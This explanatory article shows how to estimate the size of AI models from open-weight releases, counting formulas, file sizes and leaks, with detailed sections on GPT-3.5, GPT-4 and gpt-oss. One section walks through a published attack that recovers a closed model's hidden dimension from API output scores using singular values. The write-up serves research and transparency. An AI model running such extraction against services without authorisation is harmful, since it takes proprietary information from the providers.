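# What open-weight releases reveal about the size of frontier AI models

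## What a weights release contains and how to read a model's size from it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Almost everything it has learned is stored in a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the program processes huge amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts each number a little at a time to improve its predictions of how the text continues. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* likens the weights to billions or trillions of dials. The number of weights is the usual measure of a model's size.

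American developers generally keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers, and people use these closed models through an app or a paid interface. Most leading developers do not say how many weights such models have, so outsiders can only make a black-box estimate from the model's answers or the behaviour of its service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and therefore count. Meta helped popularise open-weight releases with Llama in 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek drew new attention to them with R1 in early 2025. OpenAI and Google now also publish open-weight families while holding back their best systems.

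Outsiders want to know a model's parameter count partly because it affects what the model costs to serve, and so whether the price covers that cost. A bigger model needs more memory and usually more arithmetic per word. Parameter count also goes into any estimate of training compute, the total arithmetic used in training. And it helps explain why a new model beats its predecessor, which test scores alone can't do. If the new model has ten times the parameters, much of the gain may have come from scale, which a rival with enough chips can copy. If it is no bigger and was trained on no more text, the developer has probably found better data or better methods.

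### Where the parameters sit

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's hidden dimension. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. An embedding table before the first layer has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and a second table after the last layer converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token. The tables and layers are made of matrices, which are rectangular grids of weights, so counting the weights is mostly multiplication. For example, a grid of 5,000 by 2,000 holds 10 million weights.

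In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights in every layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, as *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) describes it, a set of smaller parallel networks, the experts, replaces the feed-forward network. A small extra matrix, the router, scores the experts for each token and picks a few. Such a model therefore has two sizes. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) defines total parameters as all the parameters in the network, and active parameters as those in the chosen experts plus those that every token uses.

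The two sizes affect memory and computation differently. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, has 47 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active, because each token uses two of the eight experts in a layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model does as much arithmetic per token as a 13-billion-parameter model, but the machine must still hold all 47 billion parameters in memory.

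Those two figures are enough to calculate how many parameters are shared and how many belong to the experts. The total is the shared part plus eight sets of experts, and the active count is the shared part plus two, so the difference of 34 billion is six sets. Each set therefore has about 5.7 billion parameters, and the shared part has a little under 2 billion. The guide puts the shared part at about 5 billion, but then more than 15 billion parameters would be active. The "8x7B" in the name would mean 56 billion if taken literally, so names are a poor guide to size.

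### What is in the download

A release is a folder, usually on the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. The weight files take up nearly all of its space. The configuration file is a short text file that gives the number of layers and experts, the dimensions and the vocabulary size. In NM Testing's *gptoss-NVFP4A16*, a compressed variant of an OpenAI model, the first of nine weight files is 4.39 gigabytes and the configuration file is 2.39 kilobytes. The folder also has a chat template, which arranges a conversation in the layout the model expects. A release also needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens.

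Releases also include documents. Red Hat AI's *gpt-oss-120b*, a copy of the OpenAI model at its original size, has a licence and a README that serves as the model card, the developer's description of the model. Some releases add code for running the model, and a few add the code that trained it. Unlike the model card, the matrix shapes in the weight files don't depend on the developer's word, because a model with the wrong shapes won't run.

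A short script can read those shapes without downloading hundreds of gigabytes of weights. In the common safetensors format, each weight file starts with a header, and Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows how to fetch only that part. The script reads the first eight bytes, which give the header's length, and then the header, which lists the name, number type and shape of every matrix in the file. Multiplying the dimensions of each matrix and adding the results gives the parameter count. For BLOOM, an open-weight model from the BigScience research project, the count is 176,247,271,424.

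The header count may include values the model didn't learn. GPT-NeoX-20B, from the research group EleutherAI, has 20.55 billion 16-bit numbers in its files and another 184,549,376 small integers. The integers are almost certainly fixed tables that the program uses while running, not learned weights.

### The counting formula

The configuration file gives a second route to the same number. Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro (2026), in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, set out the full sum for a standard mixture-of-experts transformer. With slightly simpler symbols, it is:

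Total = 2Vd + L(2d² + 2dc + 2d) + d + 3dh[(L − M) + Mn] + Mdn

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, d the hidden dimension and L the number of layers, of which M have experts. Each of those M layers has n experts, each with inner width h. The key and value matrices in attention have width c, which designers often make smaller than d to save memory.

The first term counts the two vocabulary tables. The second counts four attention matrices in every layer, two of d by d and two of d by c, plus 2d for some small scaling vectors. The lone d is one more such vector at the end. The third term, which counts the experts, is nearly always the largest. Each expert usually has three matrices, as *MoRE* (2026) also notes, and so contributes 3dh. A layer without experts counts as having one. The last term counts the routers.

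For active parameters, K, the number of experts each token uses, takes the place of n in the expert term:

Active = 2Vd + L(2d² + 2dc + 2d) + d + 3dh[(L − M) + MK] + Mdn

The router term is counted in full because the router has to score every expert before it can choose. Brogueira and colleagues trained a small model with 9 layers, 4 of which have 27 experts each. For its dimensions, the two formulas give 1.01 billion total parameters and 302 million active parameters, which match the reported figures.

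An invented model with round numbers makes the proportions easier to see. It has a vocabulary of 100,000, a hidden dimension of 5,000 and 50 layers. Each layer has 100 experts of width 2,000, and each token uses 4 of them. The keys and values have width 1,000.

| Part | Calculation | Total | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary tables | 2 × 100,000 × 5,000 | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Attention | 50 × (2 × 5,000² + 2 × 5,000 × 1,000) | 3 billion | 3 billion |
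| Experts | 50 × (100 or 4) × 3 × 5,000 × 2,000 | 150 billion | 6 billion |
| Routers | 50 × 5,000 × 100 | 0.025 billion | 0.025 billion |
| Whole model | | about 154 billion | about 10 billion |

The scaling vectors add half a million parameters, too few to matter. The experts hold 97% of the parameters, so four numbers from a configuration file are often enough to calculate most of a model's size. Ollama's download page for *qwen3.5:35b*, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, lists 40 layers, a hidden dimension of 2,048, and 256 experts of width 512. If every layer has experts, they hold 40 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 512, or 32.2 billion, of the 35 billion parameters in the model's name. The same calculation works on far larger releases, including xAI's Grok-1.

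The formula gives the wrong size when a model departs from the standard design. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a released model from Gnani.AI with exactly 31,749,975,232 parameters. It has 128 experts of width 1,856 in each of 23 layers, with a hidden dimension of 2,688. The standard three matrices per expert would give 44 billion parameters, more than the entire model. The model uses a simpler feed-forward network with two matrices per expert, which gives 29.4 billion and fits within the total. Another 23 of its 52 layers are Mamba layers, an alternative to attention that needs its own formula. Where the formula and the header disagree, the header is right because it lists the matrices the model contains.

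Developers also disagree on what to include in active parameter counts. Raj and colleagues started from an NVIDIA model and, using NVIDIA's convention, report 3.31 billion active parameters. Including the input vocabulary table raises that to 3.75 billion. Brogueira and colleagues count both the input and output tables, while OpenAI counts only the output table. A 10% gap between two companies' active counts may therefore come entirely from different counting conventions.

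### Checking the count against the size of the files

File size gives a check that does not depend on the configuration file at all:

Bytes ≈ parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

BLOOM's parameter count is easy to work out from its file size because every weight is stored in 16 bits, or two bytes. The index in Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* gives a total size of 352,494,542,848 bytes, exactly twice the parameter count. The invented model would take about 308 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

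Quantization makes this harder because it stores each weight in fewer bits, which shrinks the file without changing the parameter count. The invented model takes 154 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight and 77 at 4 bits. Someone who saw only the 77-gigabyte file and assumed 16 bits per weight would conclude that the model had 38.5 billion parameters.

Developers also mix precisions in one file, typically compressing only the experts. Suppose the invented model stores its experts at 4.25 bits per parameter (four bits each, plus a scaling factor shared by a block of weights) and everything else at 16. The experts then take 79.7 gigabytes and the rest takes 8.1, for a total of about 87.7. Assuming 4 bits per parameter for the whole file gives 175 billion parameters, which is 14% too many, while assuming 16 bits gives 44 billion.

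The check can still be very accurate with the right bit widths. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts 114.71 billion of the larger model's parameters in the expert layers, at 4.25 bits each, and 2.12 billion elsewhere. If the 2.12 billion take 16 bits each, the files should come to 65.2 gigabytes. OpenAI states a size of 60.8 GiB, which is 65.3 gigabytes because a GiB is about 7% larger than a gigabyte. But *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) lists a repackaged version of the same model at 63,387,346,208 bytes, nearly 2 gigabytes smaller. Whoever converts a model can choose different bit widths for some of the matrices.

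Labels are even less precise. The Qwen file on Ollama is labeled 4-bit, but its 35 billion parameters take up 24 gigabytes, or about 5.5 bits each. Estimating the model's size from the label would give 48 billion parameters.

Packing can also make the header count wrong. A forum answer in *Parameter Count & Shape Discrepancies in 4-bit vs. Higher bit LLM models* explains that each byte in such a file holds two 4-bit parameters, so a script that counts each stored byte as one parameter finds only half of them. For quantized releases, the size check can therefore catch a claim that is off by a factor of two, but it can't settle a dispute over a few percent unless the bit width of every matrix is known.

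### What the weights leave unknown

A parameter count does not give training compute. The usual approximation, which goes back to Kaplan and colleagues in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), is:

C = 6ND

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that the 6 covers a forward and a backward pass. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which computes the corrections, takes about twice as many operations. In a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the active parameter count, since each token uses only some of the experts. For the invented model, using the total would overstate the compute fifteenfold.

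The weights give N but no information about D, because training on more text changes the values of the weights without adding any. Training the invented model on 10 trillion tokens gives a C of 6 × 10²³, and training it on 40 trillion gives 2.4 × 10²⁴, but the files are the same size to the byte in both cases.

A small model can take more compute to train than a much larger one. *UberWeb* (2026) tabulates training compute for a range of open models. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and trained on 17 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Qwen3-8B, a dense model with a fiftieth as many total parameters, took 1.7 × 10²⁴ because it trained on 36 trillion tokens. Both figures depend on token counts that the developers published. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss gives the dataset size only as "trillions of tokens", which could mean two trillion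 or twenty, a tenfold difference in training compute.

Even when D is known, the estimate of C is rough. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates training emissions from published model information, uses a constant from 5 to 8 depending on the architecture, and Brogueira and colleagues warn that dense and mixture-of-experts models with equal active parameter counts do not necessarily use equal compute. Another way to estimate C is to multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved, but the weight files don't contain those numbers either.

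Training compute matters legally in Europe because the AI Act uses a compute threshold to help decide which models pose systemic risk. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out how developers should calculate this compute. The Commission accepts an error of 30% either way. It wants the total to include, for example, the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples. Applying 6ND to the final training run would miss that compute.

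The Commission lets developers leave out exploratory research and failed experiments in making synthetic data, so the official figure can fall well short of the total that went into developing a model. The weights don't reveal the difference, because they come only from the version that worked. Raj and colleagues are unusually frank about work that nobody could have inferred from their published checkpoint, the model's saved weights. They tried a larger vocabulary and dropped it. In an early run, weights that should have stayed frozen drifted until a benchmark score fell close to chance. They also describe two studies of possible repairs, whose models they did not release.

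The files also don't include the training data or a list of it. Outsiders know about the data behind gpt-oss only from OpenAI's own description, which says, for instance, that it was text only and leaned towards science and coding.

The published checkpoint may not be the model that customers used. A company can publish one checkpoint and serve another that has had further training. It can also serve a quantized copy, or put hidden instructions and filters around the model. Outsiders can't compare the two files directly because they have only the published one, but they can send the same prompts to the downloaded model and to the service and compare the answers. A close match is decent evidence that the models are related, though it doesn't rule out that the service runs a slightly later checkpoint.

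### Open-weight and open-source

News reports often use "open-weight" and "open-source" to mean the same or nearly the same thing. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* distinguishes them, but defines open source as having public source code, and on that basis says that the Chinese model Kimi can be both. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires far more in its Open Source AI Definition. A developer must release the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe all the training data but need not make all of it public.

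Few well-known models meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. According to its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the models that passed its trial of the definition are mostly research projects such as Pythia and OLMo, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing components, licence terms or both. The organisation adds that these results are not certifications. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe the definition requires, though it points to a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together.

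The distinction hardly matters for finding a model's size, because the weights are enough. It matters a great deal for estimating training compute, where the missing number is D, which a full description of the data would normally supply. European law requires less than the Open Source Initiative does. According to *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, the AI Act's open-source exemption requires a free licence, public weights, and information on the architecture and on how to use the model. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk or models whose licences allow only research or non-commercial use.

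## OpenAI: unconfirmed sizes for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and what gpt-oss shows

OpenAI used to publish the sizes of its models, even when it kept the weights private. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists the parameter count, number of layers and hidden dimension for eight versions of the model. The smallest has 125 million parameters. The largest, which people usually mean by GPT-3, has 175 billion parameters, 96 layers and a hidden dimension of 12,288. Each version was trained on 300 billion tokens. At roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, training the largest took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.2 × 10²³ operations.

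OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, leaves out the model's size, its hardware, its training compute and how OpenAI built the dataset. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models, and said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of transparency. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) rejected the safety reason and argued that OpenAI kept the design secret because rivals could copy it. The figures in circulation for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are all unofficial, and some have very little evidence behind them.

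### GPT-3.5: 175 billion or 20 billion

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 with a model from the GPT-3.5 series, whose size OpenAI did not disclose. Writers used GPT-3's figure of 175 billion parameters instead. The Memo (2023), an AI newsletter, listed that figure for ChatGPT that February and marked it as an estimate. Others stated it as fact, including Wang (2024), who gives it for GPT-3.5 in *Why Bigger Isn't Always Better for Language Models*. The guess was reasonable in early 2023 because GPT-3.5 was developed from GPT-3. But nobody had measured the model's size, and OpenAI could have trained a smaller model and released it as GPT-3.5.

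The rival figure of 20 billion parameters came from a Microsoft paper in October 2023. *CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023) compared a small code-writing model with much larger ones and gave that size for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model in the series. Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor, so the figure seemed more credible and looked like an accidental disclosure by insiders.

Singh and colleagues withdrew the paper four days after submitting it. In their notice, they called the ChatGPT figure conjecture and said they had no direct knowledge of it, having relied on a single article that they had failed to cite. The blogger SomeOddCodeGuy, in *Clearing up confusion*, followed the notice's link to a Forbes article from February 2023. One sentence there gives 20 billion parameters for ChatGPT and 175 billion for GPT-3, without a source. The article came out before GPT-3.5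 Turbo, so it can't have been describing that model. The true number may still be 20 billion, but the Microsoft paper adds no evidence beyond that sentence in Forbes.

### GPT-4: about 1.8 trillion

Early figures for GPT-4's size varied widely. The LifeArchitect web page *GPT-4* put the model at about 5.7 times the size of GPT-3, or 1 trillion parameters, and cited a Semafor article from March 2023. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) gives an estimate of about 17 trillion parameters and about 28 trillion training tokens.

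The 17 trillion came from OpenAI's own technical report. To predict how well GPT-4 would do, OpenAI had fitted a curve to much smaller models:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is the model's error in predicting the next token, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants. The cyber-defense study estimated GPT-4's size from its error by assuming that the model followed the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, which relate this kind of error to model size. But OpenAI had plotted compute as a fraction of GPT-4's own, which hid the absolute scale, and had measured the error on its internal code. The study therefore had to assume that errors on code and ordinary text are comparable. Code is usually easier to predict than prose, so a low error on code would make a model look larger than it is.

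The widely repeated figure for GPT-4's size came from leaks. According to Wang, George Hotz, the founder of the driver-assistance company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 had over 1.7 trillion parameters, and Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the PyTorch software project at Meta, supported the claim. On 10 July 2023 Patel and Wong published a paid report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, with details gathered "from many sources". Those details were on Twitter and Pastebin by the next day. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarises the leaked description of GPT-4, which gives the model about 1.8 trillion parameters, 120 layers and 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process each token.

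The numbers in the specification are consistent with each other. Sixteen experts of 111 billion parameters total 1.78 trillion, which leaves a little for attention and the vocabulary tables. An "expert" must mean one expert from each of the 120 layers added together, or about 0.9 billion parameters per layer. Two of them make 222 billion active parameters, before counting the shared part. This consistency suggests that whoever wrote the specification understood the design, but it doesn't confirm the figures, because a well-informed guess would be just as consistent.

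Hotz, Chintala, and Patel and Wong may have shared an informant, and three accounts from the same engineer would look just like three independent ones. The leak is still better evidence than the Forbes sentence, because it is detailed and several people with industry contacts put their names to it. About 1.8 trillion parameters is a reasonable working figure for the original GPT-4, but it remains hearsay.

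Patel and Wong also made an argument that outsiders can check. To produce one token, a dense model has to read all its weights from memory. At 16 bits each, a trillion weights take up 2 terabytes, so producing 33 tokens a second, enough for a very fast reader, would mean reading about 67 terabytes a second. Patel and Wong calculated that a server with eight NVIDIA H100 chips could not do that. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older A100 chips, for $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. They concluded that the model reads only some of its weights for each token. But that conclusion depends on GPT-4 having more than a trillion parameters. A much smaller dense model could run at the same speed, so the speed doesn't confirm the size.

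### GPT-4o and the numbers in a medical paper

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether language models can find mistakes in clinical texts, puts GPT-4 at about 1.76 trillion parameters, GPT-4o at about 200 billion and GPT-4o-mini at about 8 billion. It also lists two reasoning models, o1-preview at about 300 billion and o1-mini at about 100 billion.

Ben Abacha and colleagues wrote that they took these sizes only from public articles, could not vouch for them, and included them only as context for the results. Their footnote lists the articles, which include a LifeArchitect page and posts on AI blogs. Even so, the numbers also looked like inside information because several of the researchers worked at Microsoft.

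Even so, they used the estimates to organize their main table, which sorts the models into groups of 7–8 billion, about 100–300 billion and about 1.7 trillion parameters. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is in the middle group, although their list of models gives no size for it. A reader who skips the footnote could easily take the table as evidence of how accuracy changes with size.

### What output scores reveal about the hidden dimension

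In early 2024 two research groups independently measured one of these undisclosed numbers, the hidden dimension. Both used services that returned the model's scores for possible next tokens along with the text. The hidden dimension limits how these scores can vary, so the groups could work it out from the scores.

At the end of a transformer, each token's position has a hidden vector x with d entries, where d is the hidden dimension. The output table W is a matrix with V rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and d columns. The model's V scores are

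s = Wx = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_d w_d

where w₁ to w_d are the columns of W. The columns stay the same for every prompt, and only the d numbers in x change. So every list of scores, however long, is a mixture of the same d lists.

Suppose a toy model has a three-token vocabulary and a hidden dimension of one, so its output matrix has a single column. If that column is (2, 1, −3), every possible set of output scores is a multiple of it, such as (4, 2, −6) or (−2, −1, 3), and all of them lie on one line in three-dimensional space. With a hidden dimension of two, they would lie on a plane. A real model might have 100,000 scores confined to a space of 4,000 dimensions.

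The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. If the columns of a matrix S are the scores from n different prompts, and the columns of X are the matching hidden vectors, then

S = WX, and so rank(S) ≤ d

The rank of S equals d when both W and X have rank d, which requires at least d sufficiently varied prompts. The rank rises with n until it reaches d.

Services usually return log-probabilities instead of raw scores, but that barely matters. The log-probability of token i is

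log pᵢ = sᵢ − log(eˢ¹ + … + eˢⱽ)

The term after the minus sign is the same for every token in one output, so subtracting each output's average removes it. The result is still a linear function of x, so it can span at most d dimensions.

Rounding errors add a little noise in every direction, so the rank of real data keeps rising past d. Researchers therefore look at singular values, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction. Sorted from largest to smallest, these values drop almost to zero after the real directions, and the number of values before the drop is d.

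In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tried this on models with known dimensions. They found 8,192 for Meta's LLaMA 65B, which is correct, and 1,599 for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,600. They found 757 for GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions but uses only 757. The method measures the number of dimensions in use, which can be slightly lower than the number in the design.

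They then applied it, with OpenAI's permission, to five of the company's closed models. They got 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for the later babbage-002. OpenAI confirmed all five results but asked them not to publish those for the two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which were still in service. OpenAI and Google also changed their interfaces to make the measurement harder or more expensive.

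Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, published an estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's embedding dimension. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs in February 2024 and saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because designers tend to choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the measured dimension. For example, 504 corrupted outputs would make 4,096 look like 4,600.

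The power-of-two argument is weak for OpenAI. Only three of the eight hidden dimensions in the GPT-3 table are powers of two, and babbage-002's 1,536 isn't one either. Several of OpenAI's choices are multiples of 512, and 4,608 (9 × 512) falls inside the measured range without assuming any corrupted outputs. Carlini and colleagues know the hidden dimension of the versions they tested but agreed to keep it private, so 4,096 is still a guess.

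The raw measurement does show that by February 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo was not the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with further training. GPT-3 has a hidden dimension of 12,288, and if GPT-3.5 Turbo had kept that design, 6,000 outputs would have shown no drop. It could still have had 175 billion parameters in a different design, but GPT-3's size was no longer a reason to assume so.

The scores can also be used to check whether a company's published weights match the model it serves. Finlayson and colleagues found that outputs from one checkpoint of Pythia-70m, a small open model, fit the space spanned by that checkpoint and not those of its neighbours in the same training run. If a company released an old closed model, anyone who had saved enough of its scores could check whether they fit the released output table, which would be a much stricter test than comparing the text of the answers. A mismatch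 would be harder to interpret, since even light further training can change the space.

### Why the hidden dimension does not give the size

For a dense model the hidden dimension is a decent clue. In GPT-3's design, each layer has about 4d² parameters in attention and 8d² in the feed-forward network, so with L layers the total is roughly

N ≈ 12Ld²

For GPT-3, with 96 layers and a hidden dimension of 12,288, this gives 174 billion parameters, close to the published 175 billion. The estimate depends on the number of layers, which the output scores don't reveal. But designers usually make wider models deeper, so the range of plausible sizes is fairly narrow. Ada and babbage, the two oldest models that Carlini and colleagues measured, have the same hidden dimensions as the GPT-3 versions with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so they are probably those sizes.

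Finlayson and colleagues reasoned the same way about GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most known transformers with a hidden dimension of 4,096, including a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, have around 7 billion parameters. They therefore thought GPT-3.5 Turbo probably had about 7 billion active parameters, but added that the total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts.

Each expert's matrices have d as one of their dimensions, but a designer can put 8 or 800 experts in a layer without changing d or the shape of the output table. An outsider therefore can't tell from the scores how many experts a model has. In August 2025 OpenAI published two models that show how much the number of experts can affect total size.

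### gpt-oss

The two models are gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, as *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) notes. Both are text-only reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released them under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence after its own misuse tests. The model card gives these figures:

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
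|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.83 billion | 20.91 billion |
| Active parameters | 5.13 billion | 3.61 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 32 |
| Experts used per token | 4 | 4 |
| Hidden dimension | 2,880 | 2,880 |
| Size of the weight files | 60.8 GiB | 12.8 GiB |

The component parameter counts match the counting formula. The card does not give the inner width of an expert, but dividing the larger model's 114.71 billion expert parameters by 36 layers, 128 experts, three matrices and a hidden dimension of 2,880 gives 2,881. The inner width is almost certainly 2,880 too, with the routers and some small additive terms making up the difference. The 5.12 billion active parameters consist of 3.58 billion in 4 of the 128 experts, 0.96 billion in attention and 0.58 billion in the output table.

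The standard formula for attention parameters assumes that the combined width of a layer's attention heads equals the hidden dimension. Each gpt-oss layer has 64 of these heads, which are parallel units that process different relations between tokens. Each head is 64 numbers wide, so their combined width is 4,096, which is larger than the hidden dimension. The standard formula would therefore give 0.70 billion attention parameters for the larger model instead of 0.96 billion. Layers alternate between attending to all earlier tokens and attending only to a window of 128, which reduces computation without changing the parameter count.

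The two gpt-oss models have the same hidden dimension, 2,880, but one has 5.6 times as many parameters as the other. If OpenAI had kept them closed and someone had measured the hidden dimension from their output scores, the dense formula with 32 layers would have given 3.2 billion parameters for both. That is not far from their active parameter counts, but their total counts are about 7 and 37 times larger than the estimate. Finlayson and colleagues were therefore right to limit their estimate to active parameters.

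OpenAI stored the experts' weights in MXFP4, a format that uses 4.25 bits per weight. It already used this format during post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions, so the released weights are not a copy compressed after training. The format lets the larger model fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one run on machines with 16 gigabytes.

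The tokenizer, o200k_harmony, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. It is the o200k tokenizer of GPT-4o and o4-mini, plus tokens that mark the parts of a conversation. With a hidden dimension of 2,880, each of the two vocabulary tables has 579 million parameters, and the model card lists 1.16 billion for both.

The card also gives the larger model's training time, 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which the weight files don't contain. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so if the chips achieved 10% of that, the total would be about 7.6 × 10²³ operations. At 6 operations per token for each of the 5.13 billion active parameters, that is roughly 25 trillion training tokens. If the chips achieved 40%, it would be nearly 100 trillion. The range is wide, and some of the hours may have gone on other work. But OpenAI's "trillions of tokens" is very unlikely to mean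 only two or three trillion, because the chips would then have run at around 1% of their peak.

In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*, a user tells gpt-oss-120b that some of its details have leaked in the last few days and asks how many experts it has per layer. The model searches the web. Neither it nor a closed model can read its own configuration file, so a chatbot's answer about its own size is only as reliable as the text it learned from or found online.

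### What the weights show about the training data

Training text leaves traces in a model's weights. Lennart Finke looked for these traces in the embedding table of gpt-oss, which has a row of 2,880 numbers for each token. The scripts accompanying Finke's *What does GPT-OSS tell us about OpenAI's training data?* measure the length of each row as a vector.

*What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data*, which Finke published under the name fi-le, reports that about 936 tokens have very short vectors, with a length of around 2. This is probably because these tokens hardly ever occurred in training. Training normally corrects a token's vector only when the token appears in the text, while a common setting called weight decay shrinks every vector a little at each step, so a vector that gets no corrections keeps shrinking. Finke also separated out the Chinese tokens and counted how often tokens'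 text occurs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Finke concludes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites. A long phrase becomes a single token only if it was common in the text from which a company built its tokenizer, so these tokens are evidence that OpenAI had collected those pages. But a company can build a tokenizer from one body of text and train a model on another. The o200k vocabulary was already public before gpt-oss came out. The gpt-oss weights added a measure of how much training each token's row had received, but only for gpt-oss. For GPT-5, Finke had to prompt the closed model itself.

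A reader of the forum version of *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data* objected that many things affect the length of these vectors, and that Finke should have trained comparison models to separate them. The reader added that the argument fails if the model uses one table for both input and output, because every row is then constantly updated. But OpenAI's figure of 1.16 billion parameters is twice the size of one table, so gpt-oss has two separate ones. The first objection remains, since OpenAI does not state how it set weight decay for the embeddings. The very short vectors are good evidence that their tokens were rare in gpt-oss's training data, but differences among the rest are much harder to interpret.

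### From gpt-oss to the closed models

OpenAI has named several features that gpt-oss shares with its closed models. The gpt-oss vocabulary is almost the same as that of GPT-4o and o4-mini. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters to remove dangerous material about biological and other weapons from the training text. It taught gpt-oss to reason with techniques similar to those it used for o3, a closed reasoning model, and says this is why the open models have a similar personality to those in ChatGPT. Outsiders can confirm the vocabulary size from the weights, but they have only OpenAI's word for the rest.

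It is also plausible that the closed models use experts and store them at about four bits per weight. Both choices make a model cheaper to run, and OpenAI clearly knows how to use them. The GPT-4 leak described a mixture of experts two years before gpt-oss. But the share of experts used for each token can differ greatly between models with the same general design. GPT-4 reportedly uses 2 of its 16 experts, or one in eight, while gpt-oss-120b uses one in 32.

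That makes it impossible to infer a model's total parameter count from its active count. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had 7 billion active parameters and the proportions of gpt-oss-20b, its total would be about 40 billion. With the proportions of gpt-oss-120b, the total would be about 160 billion, and if the model were dense, it would be 7 billion. Ordinary designs could therefore produce either of the totals in the old rumours, 20 billion and 175 billion.

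The sizes OpenAI chose for gpt-oss also don't show how large its closed models are. OpenAI meant other people to run the two gpt-oss models, so the larger fits in the memory of one data-centre chip and the smaller in that of a good home computer. OpenAI can spread its closed models over as many chips as it is willing to pay for.

OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b comes close to o4-mini on several benchmarks, but that doesn't imply that o4-mini also has around 120 billion parameters, because models of very different sizes can have similar scores. On the 2025 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, gpt-oss-20b scored 98.7% with tools and gpt-oss-120b scored 97.9%. A score of 98% for o4-mini would not have shown which of the two it resembled in size. Test conditions can evidently affect scores more than a fivefold difference in parameters does. On MMLU, a broad test of academic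 knowledge, OpenAI's own results put the larger model ahead by 90.0% to 85.3%, while independent tests for *Is GPT-OSS Good?* put the smaller one ahead.

Tests that depend on memorised knowledge separate the two models better, and newer methods of estimating size build on that. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, gpt-oss-120b scores 80.1% without tools and gpt-oss-20b scores 71.5%, a gap OpenAI attributes to size. On a version of MMLU translated into 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b averages 81.3%, against 85.2% for o4-mini and 88.8% for o3. In Yoruba, the scores are 62.4%, 70.8% and 78.0%. The closed models may be larger, but differences in training data could also explain their lead. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and a model trained on little Yoruba text will do badly in the language at any size.

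## xAI's Grok: sizes counted from published files

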